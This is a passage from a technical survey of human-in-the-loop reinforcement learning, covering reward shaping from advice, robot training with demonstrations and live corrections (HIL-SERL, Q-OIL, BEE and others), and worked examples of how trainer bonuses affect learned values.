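The extra reward now lowers each action's Q-value by that action's potential, Φ(s, a). Because this amount can differ between actions, the agent has to add it back when choosing, so it takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Knox and Stone note that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to Q augmentation, which came between the action-side methods and reward shaping in their comparison.

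Choosing suitable potentials is difficult. In *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, Brys and Taylor give the example of a designer who tries to encourage a single action by giving it a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0. Without discounting, the extra reward for taking the advised action is 0 − 1 = −1, which is a penalty. If the agent adds the potential back when choosing, the action starts with an advantage of 1 point, but the penalty removes it as the agent learns.

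In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed that the program should find the potentials itself. A trainer or designer specifies any bonus they like, written R†. The program learns a second set of values, Φ, from the negative of that bonus, and uses the latest values as potentials. Once these values have settled, they satisfy, on average,

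Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ Φ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γ Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the potential-based reward equals the bonus the trainer asked for. For example, if every step earns a bonus of 1 and γ is 0.9, Φ settles at −10 and the potential-based reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that if Φ started at zero, the best policy would stay the same.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner, giving a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. When they added this bonus directly to the reward, the agent got worse over time because it found a loop, as in the bicycle example. With the learned potentials, it reached the goal sooner than an unaided agent. In cart-pole, where the bonus was for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned, the agent could balance the pole for up to 10,000 steps.

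| Method | Average steps, whole run | Average steps, last tenth of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Bonus added directly | 6,821 | 9,511 |
| Learned potentials | 9,181 | 9,982 |

The direct bonus did much less harm here because an agent that keeps collecting it also keeps the pole up. The researchers chose the best discount factor for each method separately. When all three methods used a discount factor of 0.8, learned potentials still performed best, with 8,662 steps in the last tenth compared with 6,357 for the direct bonus.

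### The flaw in the guarantee

All the advice in those tests was helpful, so the tests could not show whether the agent would recover from bad advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that it might not. Harutyunyan co-wrote this correction to her own earlier work.

The proof summed the bonuses from the first step of training, when Φ was still zero. But the agent returns to each state many times as Φ changes. If the sum starts at a later time t, the remainder is −Φ at time t, which can differ between actions.

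Suppose the agent is at a junction where turning left is worth 5, turning right is worth 4, and either turn ends the run. A mistaken trainer gives a bonus of 2 for turning right. The program learns Φ = −2 for right and 0 for left, so turning right earns an extra 0 − (−2) = 2. The learned Q-values are 5 for left and 6 for right, so the agent keeps choosing the worse turn.

The agent can correct this by adding the current Φ when it chooses an action. Right then counts as 6 − 2 = 4 and left as 5, so the agent turns left. But the correction subtracts what the advice added, whether the advice was right or wrong. Behboudian and colleagues found that with the correction, good advice no longer made the agent learn faster. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a little more cautiously that the correction removed much of the benefit in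 the settings they tested.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The program learns one set of values from the task's reward and another from the advice, and the agent takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ Φ(s, a)

In this version, Φ adds up the advice with its normal sign, and the weight ξ (xi) falls from 1 to 0 during training, after which only the task's reward matters. In the experiments, useful advice sped up learning, and misleading advice did not prevent the agent from finding the best policy.

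PIES closely resembles the action biasing that Knox and Stone found most effective ten years earlier. The main difference is that PIES adds up the advice the agent expects to follow in future steps, while TAMER predicts approval only for the current action. One line of research sought faster learning and the other a mathematical guarantee, but both ended up moving advice out of the reward and into the choice of action.

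The remaining weakness is that the schedule for following advice is fixed. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the agent can therefore waste time on bad advice and drop good advice too soon.

### What a wrong trainer costs

None of these studies compared all the methods under a human trainer who was consistently wrong, but a small calculation shows how the effects of such errors differ. Take a junction where turning left is worth 0.5 and turning right 0.2, with no later rewards. The trainer wrongly approves of turning right, and the model predicts 1 for right and 0 for left. The weight starts at 1 and, in methods where it decays, falls by 2% per visit. Assume that the agent has a learning rate of 0.1, never explores and already knows what both turns are worth. With reward shaping, assume that it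 has also learned to expect the full bonus.

| Use of the trainer's approval | Wrong turns | Reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added to the reward, constant weight | Every visit | 0.3 per visit, without end |
| Added to the reward, falling weight | 71 | 21.3 |
| Added to the choice, falling weight | 60 | 18 |
| Control sharing, falling probability | 50 on average | 15 |
| Action potentials with the correction, once settled | 0 | 0 |

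The last method avoids the loss because the advice no longer has any effect, so correct approval would not help either. The other methods differ most in whether the weight is constant or falls. More experience doesn't help an agent with a constant bonus, because it gets the bonus again for every right turn.

If repeated key presses raise the model's prediction of approval from 1 to 10, action biasing leads to 174 wrong turns instead of 60. Control sharing still leads to 50, because the model still rates the same action highest and the probability of following it can't exceed 1. Control sharing is therefore safer with a trainer who presses a key many times, but it can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one.

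A trainer may also keep giving wrong feedback, which keeps the traces in Knox and Stone's later system high and stops the weight from falling. The two routes then differ when the trainer's influence ends. If the program used the approval only to choose actions, the agent's estimate for turning right is still 0.2, and it turns left on the next visit. If the program added the approval to the reward, the estimate is 1.2. Even if the bonus stops at once, the agent makes 12 more wrong turns before the estimate falls below 0.5.

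## Demonstrations and live corrections in robot training

Knox and Stone found that human help works best when it guides the choice of action and leaves the reward unchanged. An intervention is the most direct way to do this, because the trainer's action replaces the agent's. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained real robot arms this way in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). Their system, HIL-SERL, combines recorded demonstrations, trial and error, and live corrections.

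### From twenty demonstrations to a working policy

One task was to push a memory module into its slot on a motherboard. Too much force tilts the module in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted. The robot received pictures from two cameras on its wrist, along with measurements of its position, speed and contact forces. It chose a small movement ten times per second, and each attempt lasted at most ten seconds.

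The trainer steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a controller for moving and turning objects in three dimensions. Before training, they use it to collect about 200 pictures of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell the two apart and supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The trainer also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

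The robot then practises while the trainer watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, the trainer takes over with the SpaceMouse for a few steps, then hands back control. Early in training, the interventions are long and show the robot how to finish from various positions. Later, short corrections are enough. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the trainer made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

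The learning method is a relative of Q-learning. A movement can have any direction and size, so the program can't compare the Q-values of every possible action. Instead, it trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose movements with high Q-values. The target for an update is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the movement the second network would choose in the next state, s′. The gripper can only open, close or stay as it is, so an ordinary DQN controls it.

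### Two stores of data

HIL-SERL has two replay memories. The first starts with the demonstrations, and the program adds the steps of each intervention to it. The second collects everything that happens during practice, including the interventions and the robot's own steps. Half of every training batch comes from each memory.

This gives the trainer's actions much more weight than the robot's. Suppose the demonstration store holds 4,000 steps and the practice store holds 32,000, the total number of practice steps for the memory module. The program then draws each demonstration step eight times as often as each of the robot's own steps. It draws each correction nine times as often, because corrections are in both stores.

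In Chen and Hickey's system, so much extra weight could make a false suggestion outweigh the car's experience. Here the arm carries out the correction, so the record holds what actually happened. If the trainer pushes the module against the edge of the slot, the next picture shows it stuck there, and the record is still of a failure even when it is drawn nine times as often.

This test gives an immediate result, but it doesn't show the value of most corrections, because they occur in the middle of an attempt and earn no reward. Their value becomes clear only after the robot has continued from that point many times, to success or failure. The classifier can also be wrong, although it was 97% accurate for the memory module.

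Luo and colleagues also warn that if the trainer keeps making long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, the Q-values become too high and learning can become unstable. They don't explain the mechanism in detail. One likely reason is that the network generalises from the trainer's successful movements to similar ones that the robot would choose, so it overestimates the value of positions from which only the trainer can finish the task.

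### Results on real robots

Luo and colleagues trained a second set of policies by imitation to find out what reinforcement learning added. These policies also started from demonstrations and received corrections, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of interventions, but they learned only to copy the person's actions and ignored the reward. The table shows success rates over 100 trials and the average time per attempt for eight of the tasks.

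| Task | HIL-SERL training, hours | Success, imitation with corrections | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds, imitation | Seconds, HIL-SERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory module | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Cable clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
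| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Handover between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

Imitation succeeded in an average of 54% of trials across the ten tasks with this comparison. Both groups had human corrections, so the corrections alone can't explain the gap. The imitating robot learned what the person did, while the other also learned which movements led to success, including some the person never made.

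The discount factor explains the gain in speed. It was 0.97 per step for the memory module, so a reward of 1 after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 at the start of the attempt, while the same reward after 8.3 seconds is worth only about 0.08. The faster policy therefore has the higher value, even if every demonstration was slow.

Luo and colleagues measured the need for help as the share of steps under human control, averaged over 20 attempts. This share fell to zero by the end of training with HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently with imitation. The trainer decided when to step in and planned to do so less often as training went on, so the decline alone is weak evidence of learning. The final trials without help are much stronger evidence.

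A robot that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also varied the memory module's starting position by only 4 centimetres and did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings.

### Where demonstrations stop helping

Small errors can compound when a robot learns only by imitation. The person who recorded the demonstrations probably kept the module close to the right path, so if the robot drifts a few millimetres to one side, it reaches a position that none of the recordings cover. Its next movement is then partly a guess, which may take it further away. If the robot has a 1% chance per step of making an error it can't recover from, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one.

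Recording more good runs may not solve this, because good runs follow much the same path. A correction begins where the robot has gone wrong, so it shows the robot how to get back. Luo and colleagues compared the two by giving some robots 200 demonstrations instead of 20, with no corrections.

| Training | Memory module | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
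| Reinforcement learning, no human help | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the motherboard and dashboard tasks, ten times as many demonstrations did not make up for the lack of corrections. On the dashboard task, reinforcement learning without corrections did worse than imitation learning. The paper does not report the total length of the interventions, so it is unclear whether demonstrations or corrections took less of the person's time.

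For flipping an object, by contrast, demonstrations followed by practice were enough. The movement is fast, and Luo and colleagues describe interventions in this task as difficult and undesirable. In another fast task, the robot learned to knock one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. It had 30 demonstrations and no corrections, and succeeded in every trial after 75 minutes of training. Demonstrations are therefore most useful when a person can show the whole movement but can't interrupt it. They also give the robot its first experience of success. It never succeeded without human help in any of the three tasks in the table.

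### Ranking an action instead of rewarding it

A demonstration contains real rewards and next states, but only for the actions that the person took. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that this is a problem for Q-learning because the network's estimates for untried actions are arbitrary, and bootstrapping can spread these errors.

Their solution is to train the network to rank the demonstrated action above all the others by a fixed margin. They add this term to the usual Q-learning error:

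max [ Q(s, a) + l(a) ] − Q(s, demonstrated action)

The maximum is over all actions a. The margin l(a) is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the Q-values at a junction are 4 for forward, 2 for left and 1 for right, and the person turned left. Adding the margin gives 4.8, 2 and 1.8, so the term is 4.8 − 2 = 2.8. Training reduces the term by raising the Q-value for left and lowering the one for forward. Once the Q-value for left is at least 0.8 above both others, the term is zero and no longer affects training.

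The margin method compares the actions directly, so it needs no invented reward like the one in Chen and Hickey's system. Repetition also matters less, because a hundred copies of the same demonstration set the same target gap of 0.8 as one copy.

A wrong demonstration can still do lasting harm. Although the size of the gap is limited, the program never deletes demonstrations and applies the margin to them throughout training, so a bad example keeps competing with the agent's own experience.

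Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games. A person played each game three to twelve times, and the agent trained on these recordings before it started to play. Over the first million steps, it scored higher than a strong DQN without demonstrations in 41 games. The DQN needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent also outperformed the best human demonstration in 14 games, whereas pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in every game.

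In Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, agents trained without the margin term started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Two other methods that put demonstrations into the replay memory without ranking the actions also did worse. Learning from real rewards and next states was therefore not enough to make full use of the recordings.

The margin method could also work with a suggestion button. The ranking term needs only a state and an action, and a key press provides both. The rewards would still have to come from the agent's own steps. Hester and colleagues applied the term only to demonstrations, so its effect on stored suggestions is untested.

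### Suggestions in Minecraft

Frazier and Riedl (2019), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, tested suggestions without demonstrations, partly because demonstrations can be costly and difficult to record. Their agent had to cross a small Minecraft map and reach a character on the far side. High walls and a hedge corridor made many places look alike, so the agent could see the same image in places where it needed to act differently.

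The agent could move forward, turn left or right, or turn around. It lost half a point per action, earned 15,000 points for reaching the character, and earned 1,500 each for entering and leaving the corridor. The trainer was a program that knew the map. It gave advice 5% or 1% of the time, with 100% or 50% accuracy.

Frazier and Riedl compared two ways of using the advice. With Feedback Arbitration, the agent follows a suggestion only when it has low confidence in its Q-values. The second method adds the same confidence check to Krening and Feigh's Newtonian Action Advice. The trainer names a compass direction, and the agent turns that way and keeps walking for two steps.

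Both kinds of agent learned much faster than an unaided DQN, although the DQN had 1,500 actions per episode and the advised agents had only 1,000. Advice worked better when it was more frequent or more accurate. Persistent directions did best when advice was both frequent and accurate. They seem to have helped the agent through stretches where the pictures gave it little information, and it spent less time along the walls.

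Even the inaccurate advice was better than none. Accuracy mattered more in the table-cleaning study by Cruz and colleagues, where a wrong move could end the attempt. In Minecraft, an agent that takes a wrong turn loses a few half-points and can walk back. The trainer labelled 50% accurate may also have been right more often than that, because its intended errors were random directions. If it chose evenly among four directions, a quarter of these would have been right by chance, making it about 63% accurate overall.

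Suggestions could still take a lot of a person's time, however. When advice was frequent, the agents used it about 75 times per episode, or nearly 19,000 times over 250 episodes. At half a second each, a person would need about two and a half hours to give that many. Recording Luo and colleagues' 20 demonstrations for the memory module took at most a few minutes of robot movement. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the total time a person spends on suggestions depends on how long the agent needs them.

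### Corrections that always count as good

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy from scratch for each task. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, instead used corrections to improve a large general model that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robots. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as a request for an espresso, and produces movements for two robot arms.

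For each new task, the researchers first train the model on demonstrations. The robots then attempt the task, and in some cases an expert takes over when they make a mistake. The researchers use all these attempts to train a second network to predict how many steps remain until success. The program uses these predictions to label each action as positive or negative, and the model learns to produce actions that match a given label. When the robot later does the task, the program gives the model the positive label.

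The label depends on how much progress the robot makes over the next 50 steps, which last one second. Suppose the network predicts that 600 steps remain. If it predicts 530 after another 50 steps, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction, so the action's advantage is +20. If it predicts 580, the advantage is −30. The program compares the advantage with a threshold for the task, usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive.

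The program skips this comparison for human corrections and labels them all positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, and they found it useful in practice. But a slow correction with an advantage of −30 then receives the same label as an excellent one. The robot has carried out the correction and recorded its result, but the label ignores that result, so in this respect the correction is used like an unverified suggestion.

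The researchers use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find alone, while the robot refines the details through its own attempts. The researchers don't expect corrections to teach everything. They note that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts are inconsistent, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed.

Training on robot attempts more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. The failure rate fell by about half. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds of training used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with interventions. Output per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second.

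It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the corrections, because the paper does not compare training with and without them on the same task. In a simpler laundry task, two rounds without corrections increased output by 50%. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. The model had already learned to fold clothes from demonstrations, so it could improve through practice. A new policy that has never succeeded may need more help.

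### Letting a program decide when to step in

In all these robot systems, an expert has to watch closely to make good corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still uses 20 demonstrations followed by SpaceMouse corrections. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives most of the trainer's work to a program. It keeps HIL-SERL's learning method and two data stores, but adds a second agent that chooses who controls the arm.

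This second agent can leave control with the robot's own policy, move the arm back towards a point on a successful demonstration, or run a prepared sequence of movements based on the estimated positions of the objects. It learns the value of each option by Q-learning and receives a small penalty for using assistance. A person can still take over in an emergency.

The program may keep choosing reliable assistance and never detect that the robot has improved. Ilhan and colleagues saw a related problem when constant advice left an agent without experience of its own choices. Lin and colleagues therefore make the robot act alone at regular intervals. These solo periods become longer if the robot makes enough progress and stays close to the demonstrated path, and shorter if it strays too far or needs a safety stop.

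The researchers tested the system on five tasks, with 60 final trials for each. It succeeded in 89.7% of trials on average, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL, which they also trained. The difference in human effort was larger, with people controlling the arm for 0.77% of the system's training steps and 54% of HIL-SERL's.

The robot did not need less help overall, with human and automatic assistance together still taking up 56% of its training steps. But in a task where the arm had to move a ring, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

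Without the prepared movements, the robot's final success rate was zero in both tasks where the researchers tested this. Without the option of returning to the demonstrated path, it was about 50%. When the program chose among the three options at random with fixed probabilities, the robot succeeded in 75% and 80% of trials, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system. Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore came from having useful assistance available, and less came from learning when to use it. Someone has to prepare that assistance for each new task, and the figure of 0.77% does not include this work.

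## Bonus rewards for human corrections on robot arms

HIL-SERL gives human corrections extra weight in training but no extra reward. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) gave a bonus reward to every step on which a person took over. This resembles the elevated rewards in Chen and Hickey's replay memory, except that the robot carries out each correction. A bonus can still mislead the robot if the correction is poor, so the researchers first measured how well people correct robots.

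### How people correct a robot

Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps. The arm learned with HIL-SERL, and people took over with a SpaceMouse when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. The researchers used a fully trained policy to estimate how many steps the arm was from the goal at any moment.

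In every participant's data, the arm was making less progress just before a takeover than at other times. A simulated trainer that stepped in when progress had stalled over the last nine steps predicted 61% of the real interventions, while one that reacted to single poor actions predicted 45%. But only 17.5% of the first trainer's predictions were right, so stalled progress is far from a complete explanation. The study's instructions may also have contributed to the finding, since they listed insufficient progress as one of two reasons to take over.

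*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) provides a partial check with 3,585 corrections that 120 people made by hand to a real arm. The timing of the corrections depended on how the arm had been moving and not only on where it was, which fits the first study. However, predictions improved when the researchers left out the arm's distance from the goal. People seemed to respond more to whether the arm was moving efficiently and in the expected direction. The two findings are compatible because an arm can be far from its goal and still be making good progress.

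To measure the quality of corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps needed to reach the goal after a person's action by the number needed after the best action. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations, where 1 is perfect. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended further from the goal than it started. Only 52% to 70% of corrections were better than the action the robot had planned.

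The ranking is more reliable than the exact ratios. If the arm is 40 steps from the goal, a ratio of 3.16 means that one small movement increases the remaining distance to 126 steps. That could happen if the arm dropped an object, but some high ratios may come from errors in the estimates or from actions very close to the goal. People also made corrections when the robot was already in trouble, and those positions may be harder than the ones in a demonstration.

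People's corrections also often differed from the robot's final solution, so a robot that simply copied them could abandon a solution that suited it better. Teegavarapu and colleagues wanted the robot to try the corrections and then evaluate the results itself.

### How a bonus spreads backwards

Suppose an arm is about to insert a peg, and moving the peg straight to the hole is worth 0.70. If the arm mistakenly jams the peg against the rim, a person corrects it, and this correction is worth 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the mistake is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the arm should move the peg straight to the hole.

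A bonus of 0.5 raises the value of the correction to 1.1. Bootstrapping then raises the value of the mistake to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and the arm learns to jam the peg because a rewarded correction follows. Bootstrapping also spreads the inflated value to earlier steps.

A takeover usually lasts many steps, and each step earns its own bonus, so even small bonuses can add up. In most of their experiments, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a bonus of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99. With a single value estimate, 100 consecutive steps of human control would add about 1.6 to the value at the start of the takeover, more than the reward of 1 for completing the task.

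### Two value estimates

Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates. One uses only the task's reward:

Target for the task estimate = r + γ Q(task)(s′, a′)

The other includes the bonus b, which is zero when the robot acts alone, but takes its future value from the task estimate:

Target for the optimistic estimate = r + b + γ Q(task)(s′, a′)

The robot's policy learns to choose actions with a high optimistic estimate. The bonus raises this estimate for the correction itself, but the update for the step before it uses the task estimate, which doesn't include the bonus.

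| Action | Task reward only | One estimate with bonus | Optimistic estimate in Q-OIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move straight to the hole | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Jam the peg | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Make the person's correction | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With two estimates, the mistake's value stays at 0.54 and the arm moves straight to the hole. If the arm jams the peg anyway, it is likely to try the correction. Potential-based shaping makes extra rewards cancel out along a route, whereas Q-OIL limits the bonus to the steps that received it. The result is similar to Knox and Stone's action biasing.

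Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated the difference on a 20-by-20 grid with a simulated trainer that made mistakes. With one estimate, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two estimates, the values rose steadily towards the goal, and the agent learned an efficient route.

### Why the bonus fades

The optimistic estimate moves towards the average of its targets for similar steps, so the bonus depends on how often a person was in control. If a person made the correction every time, the average bonus is 0.5. If the robot later makes the same movement nine times as often as the person did, the average falls to 0.05. Once interventions are rare, the two estimates are almost the same.

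This also limits the harm from a poor correction. Suppose the person's correction of the jammed peg is worth 0.6, but another movement is worth 0.8. The bonus raises the correction's value to 1.1, so the robot copies it. Each copy adds a record without a bonus, which lowers the average bonus. After one human correction and two copies, the average bonus is 0.17 and the correction counts as 0.77, so the robot switches to the better movement.

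If the person has made the same poor correction fifteen times, the robot needs 23 copies before it switches. Repetition can't raise the average bonus above 0.5, but it makes the bonus last longer. This calculation assumes that the robot already knows the value of the better movement and that the program draws all records equally often. It also leaves out a small imitation term, which trains the policy to copy human corrections directly. Its weight is fixed at about 0.1, so it doesn't fade as the bonus does.

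### Rescues that make mistakes look good

As Luo and colleagues warned, long rescues can inflate Q-values even without a bonus, so keeping the bonus out of the task estimate doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right. If the robot alone could achieve only 0.2 from the jammed position, jamming the peg should be worth 0.18 instead of 0.54.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured this effect in HIL-SERL. For successful attempts in which a person had stepped in, they compared the robot's estimates just before the takeover with the discounted reward it then received. The estimates were too high in all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11, even though the reward included the benefit of the person's help.

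PACT uses demonstrations to learn what normal progress looks like, then searches for a drop in progress before each takeover. If the network values the robot's rejected action at 0.6 and the person's at 0.5, PACT subtracts the difference of 0.1 from the target for the last step of the faulty stretch, and less from the targets for earlier steps. It also trains the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

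PACT raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. The changes to the targets seem to matter, since success on an insertion task after 30 minutes was 90% with the full system and 60% without them. But they didn't make the estimates more accurate overall. PACT's estimates were too low in every task, and in four of the five they were further from the actual reward than HIL-SERL's. The benefit may come from making the robot cautious about actions that led to a takeover. PACT also assumes that the person's action is better than the robot's, which was often untrue in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

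*RLIF* (2023) describes an older method that treats a human takeover as a sign of failure. It penalises the steps that lead to one and needs no reward from the task. This avoids rewarding mistakes, but when Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the method with real people, it didn't learn either of their two tasks in the time available.

### What the bonus achieved

In that test, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. A method that only imitated the corrections made some progress, but HIL-SERL and *RLIF* failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps.

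One person trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The paper's figure is "10–50%", which probably means percentage points, because the other methods sometimes had success rates close to zero. The researchers tested each version of the policy on only 10 to 20 attempts per task.

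The clearest test of the bonus used two robot arms and a large model that had already learned from demonstrations. The researchers left this model unchanged and trained a smaller network to adjust its movements, using either Q-OIL or the same method without the bonus. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open a backpack's side pocket and put the bottle inside. In the other, it had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker.

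| | Bag assembly, no bonus | Bag assembly, bonus | Coffee pouring, no bonus | Coffee pouring, bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Test attempts | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The robot learned to pick up the bottle under both methods, but it could get the bottle into the pocket only when trained with the bonus. Takeovers in this task fell from 36 to 17. Human effort fell by a smaller proportion, because the remaining takeovers seem to have been about 50% longer on average.

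The difference in bag assembly is too large to be due to chance in the 30 test attempts. For coffee pouring, a difference of seven successes against three would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The paper appears to report one training run per method on each task, so luck during training could also have affected both results.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether the second estimate was necessary by varying the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated tasks. Success stayed stable with two estimates, but with one it fell as the bonus grew. This supports their explanation of how a bonus spreads to earlier mistakes. The test doesn't show what happens when a person repeats a poor correction many times, because the trainers were simulated and the test varied the size of the bonus, not the number of corrections.

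Another test varied the quality of the simulated trainers. The weakest completed the tasks in 42% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task, and the best always succeeded. With perfect trainers, most methods did well, including imitation. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest trainers, although its results got worse as the corrections did. Even the weakest trainers succeeded about half the time, so the test didn't cover a trainer who completely misunderstands what the robot should do.

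The six learning methods ranked in the same order with the simulated trainers as with the four real people, so the simulation was realistic in that respect. But four people is a small sample, and everyone in the earlier study of corrections had experience controlling robots. Beginners might step in at different times or make different mistakes.

### Following people where they agree with themselves

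Q-OIL gives every correction the same bonus, whether the person acted confidently or was guessing. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, tried to tell these cases apart. They analysed 20 recordings of people hanging up a decorative knot. People's movements were similar when they picked it up but varied much more where the task required precision. The researchers' system, SiLRI, keeps the robot close to the average human action where people are consistent and gives it more freedom elsewhere.

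SiLRI sets one limit for the whole action. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, set a separate limit for each part of it, such as the movement of one joint. When people corrected an arm plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one. BEE predicts the average correction and its spread for every joint, then aims to keep this number below 0.3:

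Average over all joints of [(robot's action − predicted correction) / spread]²

Suppose the spread is 0.2 for the elbow and 0.6 for the wrist. If the robot differs from the predicted correction by 0.1 at the elbow and 0.3 at the wrist, the average is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25, which is within the limit. If the two differences are swapped, the average is about 1.14, and training pulls the elbow back towards the human correction. Within the limit, training favours actions with higher Q-values while keeping the robot near the movements of the large model it started from.

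The researchers compared BEE with RLT, which treats all corrections alike, and DSRL, which doesn't use corrections. Every method started from the same model and had the same number of robot attempts.

| Task | Starting model | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% |
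| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

People controlled an average of 30.5% of training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. On the phone charger task, training the starting model to imitate people's imperfect corrections lowered its success rate from 90% to 63%. RLT also did worse than the starting model, although it reached 97% with roughly three times as much data.

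Replacing BEE's separate limits for each joint with a single limit for the whole action made no difference to final success with the charger, but success with the snack packet dropped far below BEE's 85%.

BEE measures whether corrections are consistent, not whether they are right. A person who always pushes the charger in at the same wrong angle produces a small spread, so BEE would keep the robot close to that angle. More such corrections would keep the spread small, although the program doesn't let it fall below a fixed minimum. Poor results wouldn't let the robot move further from that angle, because the limit depends only on the corrections. The bonus in Q-OIL, by contrast, shrinks as the robot tries the movement for itself. The researchers also note that BEE's predictions are less reliable where people have made few corrections.

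### Treating a correction as a preference

A correction can be useful without being the best possible action. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat it as evidence that the person's action was better than the one the robot had proposed. Their program stores both actions and trains the policy to reduce this number:

(distance from the person's action) − (distance from the rejected action)

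Suppose the robot proposed a sideways movement of 0 and the person chose 0.3. For a new action of 0.1, the distance from the person's choice minus the distance from the robot's proposal is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. For 0.3 the result is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and for 0.5 it is still 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Because the result stops falling at 0.3, training pushes the robot as far as the person's action but no further, however often the person repeats the correction.

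A gate between 0 and 1 controls the strength of this push. Its target depends on A, the Q-value of the person's action minus that of the robot's current action:

Gate target = 1 / (1 + e^(−A))

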